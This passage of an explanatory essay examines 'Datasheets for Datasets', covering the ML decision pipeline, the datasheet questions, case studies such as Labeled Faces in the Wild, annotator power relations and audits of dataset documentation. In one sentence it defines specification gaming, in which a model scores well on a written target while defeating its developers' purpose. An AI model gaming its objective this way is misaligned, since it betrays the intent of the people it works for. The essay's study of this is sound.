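# Datasheets for Datasets and the Limits of Dataset Documentation for AI Transparency

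## What is a datasheet, and which decisions make up an AI system?

A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer a set list of questions about it: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others should use it for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues) proposed the idea in a March 2018 draft, and the final version appeared in December 2021 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Gebru and colleagues started with data because machine-learning models, the programs behind most of what people now call AI, get their behaviour from examples. A model is unlikely to work well on people or conditions that its examples do not resemble.

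The data are only one part of an AI system, though. People make many other decisions between the dataset and the result a user sees, and we need to know what those decisions are before we can judge how much a datasheet can show.

### From dataset to system

A dataset is a collection of examples. Suppose a firm wants help sorting job applications and has kept those of the past ten years, each with a manager's rating of the candidate. The rating is the label, the answer attached to an example, and the managers who assigned the ratings are the annotators. The firm's developers must choose a target variable, the measurable quantity the model will predict. They want to know who would do the job well, but nobody has measured that, least of all for the candidates the firm turned away, so they choose to predict the manager's rating instead. The rating is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in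 place of what one wants to know. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives other common proxies, including arrests in place of crimes and the pain medication a doctor prescribes in place of the patient's pain.

Next the developers divide the dataset. They use most of it for training and hold back two smaller parts, one for comparing models and one, the test set, for the end. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's predictions come close to the labels. Developers usually train several candidates with different designs and settings, compare them on the first held-back part, and keep the one that scores best on their chosen measure. After choosing a model, they run it on the test set to estimate how well it will do on applications that played no part in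 training. The estimate is good only as long as future applicants resemble past ones.

For a new applicant, the model typically produces a score, say 0.64. The firm needs a decision, so somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system treats a case as positive (here, by passing the applicant on to an interview). Somebody also chooses the output presentation, the form in which the recruiter sees the result. The same 0.64 can appear as a number, as the word "medium", as 31st place in a list of 200, or as a sentence recommending an interview. The system that people use consists of the model, the threshold, the output presentation and the office procedures around them.

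Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, fit this scheme except that their initial labels come from the text itself. They predict the next word from the words before it, as Gebru explained in an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Annotators come in later, when developers add examples that people have written or rated.

### The decision pipeline

At every step somebody had to choose something. The decision pipeline is the whole sequence of these human choices, and one can divide it into seven stages:

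1. Problem definition. Someone decides that a prediction would help and picks the target variable.
2. Collection. Someone chooses which people, places or documents the examples come from, and what to record about each.
3. Labelling. Annotators attach an answer to every example, or the creators take the answers from an existing record.
4. Model choice and training. Developers pick the kind of model, the information it may use and the measure of success, and keep one candidate out of those they have trained.
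5. Testing. Developers decide which data and measures to test the model on, and what result is good enough.
6. Output presentation. Someone sets the threshold, if there is one, and the form in which a result reaches a person.
7. Use and monitoring. An organisation decides who acts on the output, how much weight it carries, and how to notice when the model starts to go wrong.

Other accounts divide the process differently. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) lists five stages. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) describes a scheme by Amershi and colleagues with nine, including separate stages for cleaning the data and choosing features. The number of stages matters little, but both lists go straight from evaluation to deployment. Neither has a separate stage for how results reach a person, where two systems built on the same model can differ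 a great deal. Suresh and Guttag come closer to including one, with a "postprocessing" step in which developers turn a probability into the answer that users will see.

This order is also somewhat misleading. Suresh and Guttag point out that practitioners often use an existing dataset instead of collecting one. The people who collected and labelled the data may then never have met the people who train the model, and may have had a different problem in mind. The process is also circular, because decisions made with a model change the world that the next dataset comes from.

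It helps to keep the stages apart mainly because people tend to blame bad results on "biased data", a phrase that Suresh and Guttag consider too broad to help anyone find a remedy. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a hiring model much like the one above, which rates women as suitable far less often than men. He tries the same remedy, but it doesn't help. Her dataset had too few women in it, which is a fault of collection. His problem was in the managers' ratings, and more ratings of the same sort would have the same slant.

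Tracing a harm to the stage of the pipeline where it began is hard even for people with some training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) describes an exercise with 37 students in a graduate course, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, the students formed teams, picked a field such as lending or child welfare, and wrote down where a harm in that field might come from and how it might be fixed. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more comprehensive data. Some had trouble defining the problem. In the team working on organ transplants, some members described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would* receive one in a given hospital. Past hospital records provide labels only for the prediction task.

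This was a half-hour exercise in one class, so it is weak evidence about professionals, although Black and colleagues report that it matches their experience working with practitioners. Their survey of research on fairness in machine learning similarly found that most work concerned the modelling stage, with little on problem definition, deployment or monitoring.

Many choices in the pipeline are value-laden, meaning that they could reasonably have gone otherwise and that the alternatives differ in their effects on things people care about. For example, if the firm lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, more of the capable applicants get an interview, but recruiters also spend more time interviewing unsuitable ones. Nothing in the dataset determines how many wasted interviews are worth accepting to avoid overlooking one capable candidate, and two sensible firms could answer differently. The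 choice of file format for storing the applications, by contrast, probably matters only to the computing department. A decision can be value-laden even if nobody notices it, as when developers leave the threshold at the software's default.

Philosophers of science call the threshold problem "inductive risk." How much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to err in either direction. *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* treats inductive risk as one of three sources of values in machine learning. The others are problem formulation, the first stage in the list above, and specification gaming, in which a model does well on the target developers wrote down but defeats their purpose.

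### Where datasheets came from

Gebru was a hardware engineer before she worked on AI. At Apple she designed circuits and signal-processing algorithms for products including the first iPad, and she then took a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She told IEEE Pulse that her concern about data began with a project from that time. Her group trained a model to recognise cars in 50 million images from 200 American cities, then used the cars to estimate how each zip code's residents voted and how many had a college education. When the group discussed doing the same for crime rates, she saw that the available figures covered arrests and reported crimes, not who had committed crimes.

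Gebru's proposed remedy came from electronics, her former field. She told The Markup that students of circuit design learn about components as ideal parts that always work perfectly, but real components do not. Engineers therefore read the datasheet before using a component in a design. It gives the component's tolerances and stress test results, and may show that the component is suitable for a railway but not for a life-support machine. Even the simplest electronic component has a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues observed that machine learning had no standard process for documenting datasets. Database researchers had studied the provenance of data extensively, but people in machine learning rarely discussed it, even as their models came into use in criminal justice, hiring and finance.

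The analogy holds only in part. Any buyer can check a resistor's tolerance with a meter. Much of what a dataset's user needs to know is about how the dataset was made, such as why its creators left out some group of people, and often only the creators can supply that information.

The early proposal also drew a parallel with clinical trials. Gebru explained to IEEE Pulse that a drug tested on people who are all much alike may fail, or do harm, in the large part of the world's population that the trial left out. Image datasets can have a similar problem. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a widely used dataset, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They cite work by Shankar and colleagues, who found that a model trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, including "bridegroom", when the pictures came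 from countries such as Pakistan or India. The final version of the proposal drops the clinical parallel and keeps the one with electronics.

The scope also narrowed. The original draft of March 2018 proposed short datasheets for public datasets, commercial APIs (services that run a company's model on data that customers send) and pretrained models, which one group trains and others adapt. Datasheets for APIs and models would have had to cover some of the choices made in training and testing. The final version proposes a datasheet for every dataset but none for APIs or models. The most likely reason for the change is that by 2019 model cards covered trained models and IBM's FactSheets covered AI services, both of which the final version mentions.

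Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over roughly two years. They first tested them on two well-known datasets, one of film reviews and one of news photographs for face recognition research (Labeled Faces in the Wild). Then they gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies and asked lawyers to review the questions. They reworded questions that invited yes-or-no answers. They also moved the questions on law and ethics out of a separate section and into the sections on the relevant stages of a dataset's life, because they found product teams were more likely to answer them there. After the lawyers' comments, they stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. This means creators no longer have to judge whether their own dataset is lawful, but readers have to work that out themselves.

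The final version is written mainly for dataset creators and dataset consumers. Answering the questions should make creators think about their assumptions, possible harms and how others might use the data, ideally early enough to change course. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the task for this reason. Datasheets should also help consumers, the people who choose a dataset to train or test a model, make an informed choice. Gebru and colleagues expect that policy makers, journalists and people affected by a model may find datasheets useful as well.

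The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, in an appendix to an intermediate version of *Datasheets for Datasets*, illustrates what a consumer might gain. It reports that 77.5% of the people in the dataset are male and 83.5% are White. The dataset's creators published no such figures when they released it in 2007; these come from a later study. A developer who wanted to recognise the faces of the general public would do well to look for other data, or at least test the model separately on the groups with few pictures.

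When outsiders write a datasheet years afterwards, as Gebru and her co-authors did for the film reviews, it may help consumers, but the creators have not done the reflection that datasheets are also meant to prompt. Outsiders also lack some of the information needed, so several answers in the film-review datasheet are given as "Unknown."

Gebru and colleagues say datasheets are not a complete solution, partly because creators cannot anticipate every use of a dataset. A consumer may download the data years later, choose a new target variable, train a model, set a threshold and design a screen without the creators knowing. Which of the seven stages does a datasheet make visible, and how many of the value-laden decisions fall in the others?

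## What does a datasheet record about collection and labelling?

A datasheet covers collection and labelling more directly than any other stage of the pipeline. The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" has fifty questions in seven groups, and each group ends with space for other comments. Dataset creators skip questions that do not apply to their dataset. Gebru and colleagues would rather creators leave a gap when they do not know an answer than abandon the datasheet.

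### The seven groups of questions

In the first section, on motivation, creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, who made it and on whose behalf, and who paid for it. The section covers funding because funders may have interests that readers should know about.

Composition is the largest group, with fifteen questions. Creators describe what each example consists of, how many examples there are, whether each has a label, what information is missing and which errors they know of. They also state whether the dataset is complete or a sample of something larger and, if so, how they checked that the sample resembles the whole. Three questions apply only to data about people and cover whether the dataset identifies groups, for instance by age or gender, whether someone could identify individuals from it, and whether it contains sensitive details such as religion or health. Gebru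 and colleagues interpret "about people" broadly to include any text written by a person.

Eleven questions on collection follow, then three on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling.

The five questions on uses come closest to covering problem definition, the first stage of the pipeline. Creators list what people have done with the dataset, what else it might suit, and what it should not be used for. They also note anything about how they made it that could lead to unfair treatment of some group. Apart from past uses, these answers are predictions, because whoever builds a system from the data will choose the target variable.

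Six questions on distribution cover who will receive the data, how and when, under what licence, and whether export controls or other people's rights restrict it. Seven on maintenance cover who hosts the dataset, where to find corrections, what happens to old versions, and how long the creators may keep data about people. Version history matters because an old version can badly mislead a developer. Gebru and colleagues wrote an example datasheet for a film-review dataset. In early releases of that dataset, some reviews still contained the star rating from which the label came, so a model could score well on those reviews by finding the stars. Later versions removed the ratings, and the datasheet lists the correction.

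The legal and ethical questions, once a separate group, are now spread across the datasheet's sections. Those on identifiable people and sensitive details are under composition, those on ethical review and consent under collection, those on copyright and export under distribution, and the one on how long to keep personal data under maintenance. When product teams tried out the questions, Gebru and colleagues helped some of them fill in datasheets and saw where the questions failed to bring out the intended information, for example by drawing only a yes or no. Many questions still begin with "Is" or "Was", but they usually also ask for a description, a link or an explanation. This encourages detailed answers but doesn't guarantee them. In their own datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, Gebru and her co-authors answered the question about limits on keeping people's data with only "No."

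### Collection

The first question on collection is how the creators obtained the information in each example. It may have been observed directly, reported by people about themselves, or inferred from other data. An "age" column could hold questionnaire answers or a program's guesses from photographs, and a developer who cannot tell which may trust the column too much. If the information was reported or inferred, the creators also explain whether and how they checked it.

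Other questions cover the instruments or software used, the period of collection, and the sampling strategy, meaning the rule for which examples were included. According to the film-review datasheet, Pang and Lee, who made that dataset, took at most 20 positive and 20 negative reviews from any one author so that a few prolific reviewers would not dominate. The sample was otherwise arbitrary, and nobody tested how well it represented film reviews in general.

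For data about people, creators state whether they collected the data directly from the individuals, whether they notified them, whether the individuals consented, and whether they could later revoke consent. Creators should also reproduce the exact wording of the notice and the consent, because readers need it to judge what people agreed to. Someone who agreed to "academic research" may not have agreed to the use of their data in a commercial product.

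A single question covers who did the work and what they earned. Gebru and colleagues give students, contractors and crowdworkers as examples. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found they earned a median wage of roughly $2 an hour, with only 4% earning more than $7.25. A rate of pay can be hard to interpret because crowdworkers also spend unpaid time on the job, partly looking for tasks. The paper cites a report that put this at 18 minutes for every hour of paid work. At that ratio, a datasheet could truthfully give a rate of $6 an hour for people who made about $4.60 for each hour they worked.

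### Labeled Faces in the Wild

In a January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues included a full datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, the collection of news photographs mentioned earlier. Suppose a developer reads the datasheet while considering the dataset for an entry system in which a camera above a door compares each visitor with a stored photograph.

The dataset suits her task in one respect. Its creators made it for pair matching, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, and her system has to do the same at the door. The dataset contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, but 4,069 of those people appear only once, so all the matching pairs come from the other 1,680.

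The answers about how the creators gathered and processed the pictures are less encouraging. The creators ran an automatic face detector over photographs that software had collected from news sites. An operator then removed the false detections but could not restore the faces the detector had missed, so the dataset has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. A good score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a system will work with a camera that looks down at people from above a door. Gebru and colleagues add that the detector may have made more errors with some races, genders or ages than with others.

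The labels are names, which the operator took from the captions under the photographs. If a newspaper printed the wrong name, the label is wrong too. Some people appeared under several names, such as "Bob McNamara" and "Robert McNamara", and the creators tried to merge these under the most common one. The dataset's website lists a small number of known errors. These errors matter for pair matching because a mislabelled photograph can cause a correct answer to be counted as a mistake.

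The datasheet also covers the testing stage of the pipeline, though it only recommends a procedure. One part of the dataset is for development, and developers may test on it as often as they like. They should keep the other part, which has ten subsets, for the final model. They train on nine subsets, test on the tenth, and repeat this until each subset has been the test set once. If *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ are the ten percentages of correct answers, developers report their mean, (*p*₁ + … + *p*₁₀)/10, and its standard error, σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the ten percentages. If σ is 1 percentage point, the standard error is about 0.3, so a lead of 0.1 points over a rival model would mean very little.

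The developer learns from the datasheet that only 1.57% of the people are 20 or younger, so a school would need other test data. In a later study, crowdworkers produced the figures on age, gender and race by looking at the photographs, with three workers assigned to each. The figures for race have only three categories, White, Black and Asian, which add up to 100%. The datasheet does not record who chose these categories or what happened when the three workers disagreed.

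The people in the photographs did not consent, and the stated reason is that their pictures and captions were already public. The datasheet lists whether they were notified as "Unknown", but an answer two questions later makes clear that nobody explicitly told them about the dataset. It is also unknown whether there was an ethical review. The newspapers hold the copyright, and there is no licence. A company's lawyers could use these answers mainly to identify what they still need to find out.

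The answers on risk are the weakest part. Asked about possible harm, Gebru and her co-authors wrote that there was "minimal risk" because the data were already public. In the next answer, they advised against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement, without giving a reason. The first answer covers only the privacy of the people in the pictures, but a wrongful arrest could harm someone who is not in the dataset. A busy product team will probably answer just as narrowly, since even the people who designed the questions did.

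### What a datasheet is not

The final version keeps the objection to automating datasheets. The January 2020 draft had further disclaimers, which matter because readers may expect a datasheet to do things it is unsuited for.

A datasheet is a summary of a dataset that people write at one point in time. It does not replace the schemas that people use to classify datasets, or the tools that track provenance and versions. A provenance system records each change to the data so that someone can trace a value back to its source. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version, which works for a dataset that changes once a year but not for a constant stream of new data. For streams, they suggest changing the questions, for instance to ask for the number of examples per second instead of the total.

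A datasheet is also not proof of what a dataset contains. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the number of people as 5,749 in the text but 5,649 in a later table. The text is right, because the 1,680 people with several photographs and the 4,069 with one add up to 5,749. Most errors in a datasheet can't be found by adding up its figures, so the only remedy is to check the data.

Another disclaimer concerns construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. The managers' ratings in the hiring example have poor construct validity if managers gave high ratings to people they liked. A datasheet cannot show that labels are valid, but Gebru and colleagues note that it may contain enough information to show that they are invalid.

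Datasheets for Datasets includes an example datasheet for Pang and Lee's film-review dataset. A program labelled each review "positive" or "negative" from its star rating, though a developer who saw only the labels might assume that a person had judged the tone. On a five-star scale, four stars or more counted as positive and two or fewer as negative. On a four-star scale, three or more counted as positive and one or fewer as negative. Pang and Lee discarded everything in between. The labels therefore record only strong verdicts, and a model that does well on them has not been tested on lukewarm reviews. A developer who wants to sort customer complaints, many of which are mixed, can see this problem from the datasheet alone.

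### Instructions, disagreements and backgrounds

A datasheet covers labelling, preprocessing and cleaning in one group of three questions. Creators describe what they did, state whether they kept the raw data, and link to the software if it is available. They describe the labels themselves under composition. The question about workers and pay is under collection, so a creator who reads it literally might answer it for the people who gathered the data and leave out the annotators.

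Creators' answers to these questions show what they did more reliably than why they did it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the datasheet to record reasons as well, for example when creators fill in missing values. If some job applications lack a figure for years of experience, a creator can delete those applications or insert the most common figure. A later user who finds exactly three years' experience listed for a third of applicants will want to know which of those figures were inserted.

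The gap is wider for labels. Imagine a dataset of 10,000 online comments, each marked "offensive" or "acceptable". Its datasheet records that five crowdworkers judged every comment, that the majority vote decided the label, that the creators kept the original comments, and that the workers earned $9 an hour. This would be a respectable answer to everything on the list. But it omits the workers' instructions, so a reader can't tell whether they were supposed to count swearing between friends as offensive. It also omits how often the workers split three to two. A comment that three of the five found offensive gets the same label as one that all five did, so a model trained on the labels will learn to treat the two alike.

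The datasets on which Gebru and colleagues first tested their questions may partly explain this. One took its labels from captions and the other from star ratings. Neither relied on a group of hired annotators for opinions on a difficult matter.

Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets for that situation. It has 25 questions in five parts: the task, choice of annotators, platform, analysis of the answers, and release of the dataset. Creators reproduce the precise instructions and explain how they chose the wording. They describe any analysis of disagreements and how individual answers became the final labels. They also state whether they sought some points of view more than others, and whether the annotators included people whom a model is likely to affect.

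Questions about annotators' backgrounds are useful because people with different backgrounds can label the same data differently. Díaz and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened. In one, Patton and colleagues asked two groups to label Twitter images from young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Local people with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from graduate students in social work, although the students had training in the task. Formal expertise can also lead to labelling errors. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were more likely than lay people to mark a text as stating a medical relationship when it did not, because the experts already knew the relationship to be true.

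In 2018, Bender and Friedman made a related proposal for language data, Data Statements for NLP (natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a data statement includes the variety of language in the dataset and the demographics of its speakers. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 draft that Bender and Friedman also suggested recording the annotators' native language or socioeconomic status. A phrase that friends in one city use as a greeting may look like an insult to an annotator from another, and readers wouldn't learn of that possibility from the description "crowdworkers labelled the comments".

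Díaz and colleagues use an invented case to show what their questions can reveal. A research team wants to label how toxic each of 20,000 English-language tweets is. It chooses annotators who have experienced online harassment, since they may recognise it more readily. It also rejects anyone who fails to mark as toxic several tweets that the researchers agree are toxic. Both decisions probably increase the number of tweets labelled toxic, and both involve value judgements. Another team could reasonably prefer a cross-section of users, or object that the entry test removes some disagreement before anyone has measured it. With an ordinary datasheet, this second team might never learn that these decisions had been made.

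The case is hypothetical, so it is not evidence of how honestly or fully real teams would answer. Publishing more detail about annotators also puts their privacy at risk. If a dataset has few annotators and its creators publish their age, gender and region along with their individual answers, others may be able to identify them. Díaz and colleagues warn creators about this, and it is a good reason to publish figures for groups instead of individuals.

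### Who decides what the labels mean

Companies often pay another firm to label their data. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies this work, and several co-authors have argued that datasheets leave out the most important thing about it, namely who has the power to decide. *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on several weeks of observation at two data-labelling firms, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on thirty interviews with workers, managers and the engineers who commission the work.

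A Western European company building an identification system asked the Sofia firm for photographs of faces from five "ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. The firm's founder thought it "very debatable" whether these five could classify the people of the world, but the firm used them because the client had ordered them. The workers who collected the pictures had no say. A datasheet for these photographs would answer the question about subpopulations by listing the five groups and the share of each. The reader would not learn that the client's product had determined the categories, or that the supplier doubted them.

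Miceli and colleagues make the same complaint about the questions on who created a dataset and how much the workers earned, because the answers identify people without showing who could overrule whom. An earlier study from the same group, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), concluded that power imbalances shape the labels as well as working conditions. Annotators who are unsure about an image tend to rely on their manager's judgement, and managers rely on the client's. If every annotator gives an image the same label, it may be because the image was easy to label or because they were all following the same instruction.

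Several organisations can stand between the people who commission labels and the people who produce them. *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a harbour safety system designed to send a signal when somebody fell into the water. Researchers at a Nordic university commissioned the labels for its thermal videos from the Sofia firm, which passed the work to a partner organisation in Syria that recruited the annotators. "Contractors, paid per video" would be an acceptable entry in a datasheet, but it would leave out the two intermediaries who relayed every instruction and question.

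These firms kept records, though often for purposes that have little to do with transparency. The Buenos Aires firm began by documenting workers' errors, which its quality department turned into a scoreboard visible to the whole company. The Sofia firm wrote down each client's instructions, partly so that the client could not add requirements later and blame the firm for missing them. Such records can protect a supplier from a powerful client, and can equally help managers monitor annotators, who in Buenos Aires earned about $1.50 an hour in 2019.

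Over two and a half years, Miceli and colleagues also asked the workers what they wanted from documentation. The workers wanted information about the task, the team and the pay, and a way to send comments back to the client. In Buenos Aires, managers had set up a wiki for each project but restricted access because clients demanded confidentiality, and some workers did not know they could look at it. Datasheets are mainly for dataset creators and consumers. Annotators apply the categories to the data, but at best they count as creators who have no say in the datasheet.

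This evidence is detailed but comes from a small number of places, and the 2021 paper states that its findings do not generalise to the whole industry. Workers at the Buenos Aires workshops may also have been more guarded because the firm turned down a request for a session without managers. However, the argument about datasheets does not depend on how common these arrangements are. One dataset like the five-category collection of faces is enough to show that accurate answers to all the questions can leave out the most important decision.

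Gebru and colleagues call their questions neither complete nor prescriptive. They expect creators to change them for their own field, and suggest adding Bender and Friedman's questions to datasheets for language data. Others have since adapted the format without much difficulty. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) found that a few extra questions would be enough to cover security. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* devised a shorter form, the "data brief", because full datasheets took too much work to write for many datasets.

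The reply largely succeeds for annotators' instructions, disagreements and backgrounds. A team that has hired annotators knows what it told them and can count the items they disagreed on, so it could already add the relevant parts of CrowdWorkSheets to its datasheet. The datasheet would be longer and take more time to write, but nothing in the original proposal prevents this.

It is less convincing about power, because the people who adapt the questions are usually those whose decisions the new questions would expose. A supplier that depends on one large client is unlikely to publish its doubts about that client's categories, and confidentiality agreements may forbid it. Suppliers also have a financial reason to limit documentation. An analyst at the Buenos Aires firm told Miceli and colleagues that if a client buys eighty hours of work, spending twenty of them on documentation is "just not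 profitable."

Workers can supply some of the missing information. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), members of a workers' union gathered what they knew from experience about different companies, and a data scientist combined it into a map of the industry. Such a map needs no client's permission and can show who works for whom, but it can't show the instructions for a particular dataset. Somebody with access to the project has to write those down, and the client has to allow their release. Miceli's group asked an intern auditing the Sofia firm what might lead it to document its work more openly. The intern said the firm would do so if a customer demanded it, but had never heard of that happening.

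## How often are datasheets completed, and do they change what developers do?

Dataset creators may never write a datasheet, or may leave out the most important answers. Developers may also ignore a good datasheet. Researchers have learned a fair amount about the first two problems by auditing public dataset collections, but they know much less about whether datasheets change developers' decisions, which is much of the reason for writing them.

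The audits cover documentation of any kind, not only datasheets in the original format. Some academic researchers have published datasheets with their datasets, and Gebru and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying them in product teams. Outsiders can't count unpublished company documents, so the figures below cover only publicly visible datasets and systems.

### How much documentation exists

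Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, gives each dataset a page and suggests a template for describing it, the "dataset card". In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 58% had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty files. The 30.9% of datasets whose cards contained any text accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

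Most datasets had no documentation, but most downloads were of datasets that had some. This doesn't show that documentation attracts users. Well-known datasets often come from established research groups, which may have more time and more reason to document them.

A more recent licence audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), covered 3,338 datasets in the supply chains of models and applications, and found that 34.7% had no README, the file that holds the card. This is not evidence of progress since 2023, because Yang and colleagues counted every dataset on the site, including thousands that nobody had downloaded.

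The licence audit also found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face named their training datasets in their metadata, the structured information attached to a model. Some developers may name the data elsewhere on the page. If they don't, someone who wants to adapt the model can't look up the datasheet, even if a good one exists.

People who start from a finished product can learn even less about its data. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the data behind 54 AI systems from a public database of incidents reported in the news. They could identify the underlying model in only 25 cases. These 25 models scored an average of 2 on a list of ten items, including the size and sources of the data, and nine scored zero. The researchers used only public documents and did not ask the companies, but a journalist or an injured customer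 would usually have only public documents too.

### Which answers are missing

The most detailed audit by type of question is Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin's *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), which first appeared at a conference in 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository). Using a checklist based largely on the datasheet questions, they recorded whether each piece of information appeared on the dataset's download page, but did not check whether it was true. Very few of the 100 datasets had more than half of the items.

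The table gives some of the most and least common answers Rondina and colleagues found in each group of questions. They left out distribution because all these datasets were already public.

| Question group | Common answers | Rare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who made the dataset (86%) | Who paid for it (6%) |
| Composition | What the examples are (92%) | Whether the data are confidential (4%) |
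| Collection | How the creators obtained the data (53%) | Who did the work and for what pay (8%); ethical review (1%) |
| Processing and labelling | What the creators did (39%) | What else they could have done (2%) |
| Uses | Past uses (95%) | Uses to avoid (2%) |
| Maintenance | Who hosts or maintains the dataset (84%) | What happens to old versions (0%) |

Collection and processing were the least complete groups overall. Only two of the 38 datasets about people had any information on consent. The 2% figure for alternative ways of processing or labelling also matters, because readers who see only the method used may not realise that the creators had a choice.

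Other audits of dataset cards found a similar pattern. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards on Hugging Face. In these cards, 68% of the content on description was at least partly present, compared with 17% of the content on how the dataset was made and 9% of the content on its social impact, biases and limitations. Yang and colleagues found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. Even in the top 100, only 2.1% of the text covered impact, biases and limitations.

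The newest figures come from *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 602 research papers, each introducing a dataset, for 30 standard pieces of information. People checked the results for only 102 of the papers, so the overall figures are approximate. The average paper contained 64% of the items. More than 90% discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter said when the data were collected. Rondina and colleagues had found that information on 19% of download pages.

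The figure for limitations is high, yet the cards usually omit the topic, probably because reviewers expect a paper to discuss its limitations and nobody reviews a download page. The information may therefore be in the paper, where a developer in a hurry won't look. Other topics may not be documented anywhere. *AI Data Development* (2025) assessed only two datasets, one of them the hospital records known as MIMIC-IV, and found substantial gaps in both on collection and consent.

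A complete document can also mislead if it describes a mixed collection as though it were uniform. XTREMESPEECH is a collection of extreme speech from four countries, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) praises its documentation as otherwise exemplary. Yet the Kenyan part scored only 0.13 on kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The documentation gave a single set of answers to the standard questions for all four countries, so a developer building a filter for Kenya would not have learned of the low agreement from it.

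### Do datasheets change what developers do?

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in data they haven't seen before. She gave the same assignment to 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would find faces in its security video, and later recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. Each participant also received 171 photographs of faces, supposedly a random sample of a larger dataset, but Boyd had picked them so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people.

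Boyd gave all 23 participants the description and the photographs, and gave 11 of them, chosen at random, a datasheet as well. Participants thought aloud as they worked for about 25 minutes, and ended with a plan for what to do next. Boyd then interviewed them, leaving any direct questions about ethics until last.

Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem during the task without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet, although nobody had told them to, and four first mentioned a problem while reading it. One engineer skipped through the answers on confidentiality, joking that they had nothing to do with the job, but said "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed how using the data might affect the people in the photographs.

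The sample is too small to prove much. If datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Boyd also suggests that participants without a datasheet may have noticed just as many problems but thought them irrelevant to the task. In the interviews, 22 of the 23 participants eventually named at least one problem, and the other had a datasheet but never opened it. A datasheet may work partly by showing engineers that ethics is part of the job. If so, a manager could get some of the same benefit by asking them to consider ethical problems.

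Boyd's datasheet was also much better than most real ones. She wrote it herself and stated that the photographs were mostly of white men, the kind of warning that creators usually leave out. The experiment is therefore evidence about good datasheets, and it is weaker evidence about decisions because nobody trained a model or had a deadline. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

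Participants who noticed a problem still had to decide what to do about it. Many wanted to change the mix of faces but disagreed about the right one. Some wanted it to match the shops' customers, others wanted it to match the population of the United States, and others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two wanted whatever mix would make the model about equally accurate for everyone. One engineer, who had no datasheet, planned to write a program to darken the skin in the existing photographs. A datasheet can show that a dataset is mostly white and male, but the right mix depends on what the system is for and which errors matter most. The datasheet also did not address what was arguably the most serious problem, the shops' plan to predict suspicious behaviour. This choice of target variable appeared only in the description of the assignment.

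### What happens when practitioners fill one in

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) studied the people who would have to write datasheets. The researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company in the summer of 2020, asked them to answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and then interviewed them again.

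Of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed, only one had consistently detailed answers. The practitioners liked the idea of documentation, mainly because it would help new colleagues and reduce interruptions to their own work. But they generally didn't connect the questions with harm a dataset might cause until an interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. Five of them answered some version of "no" to the question of whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used.

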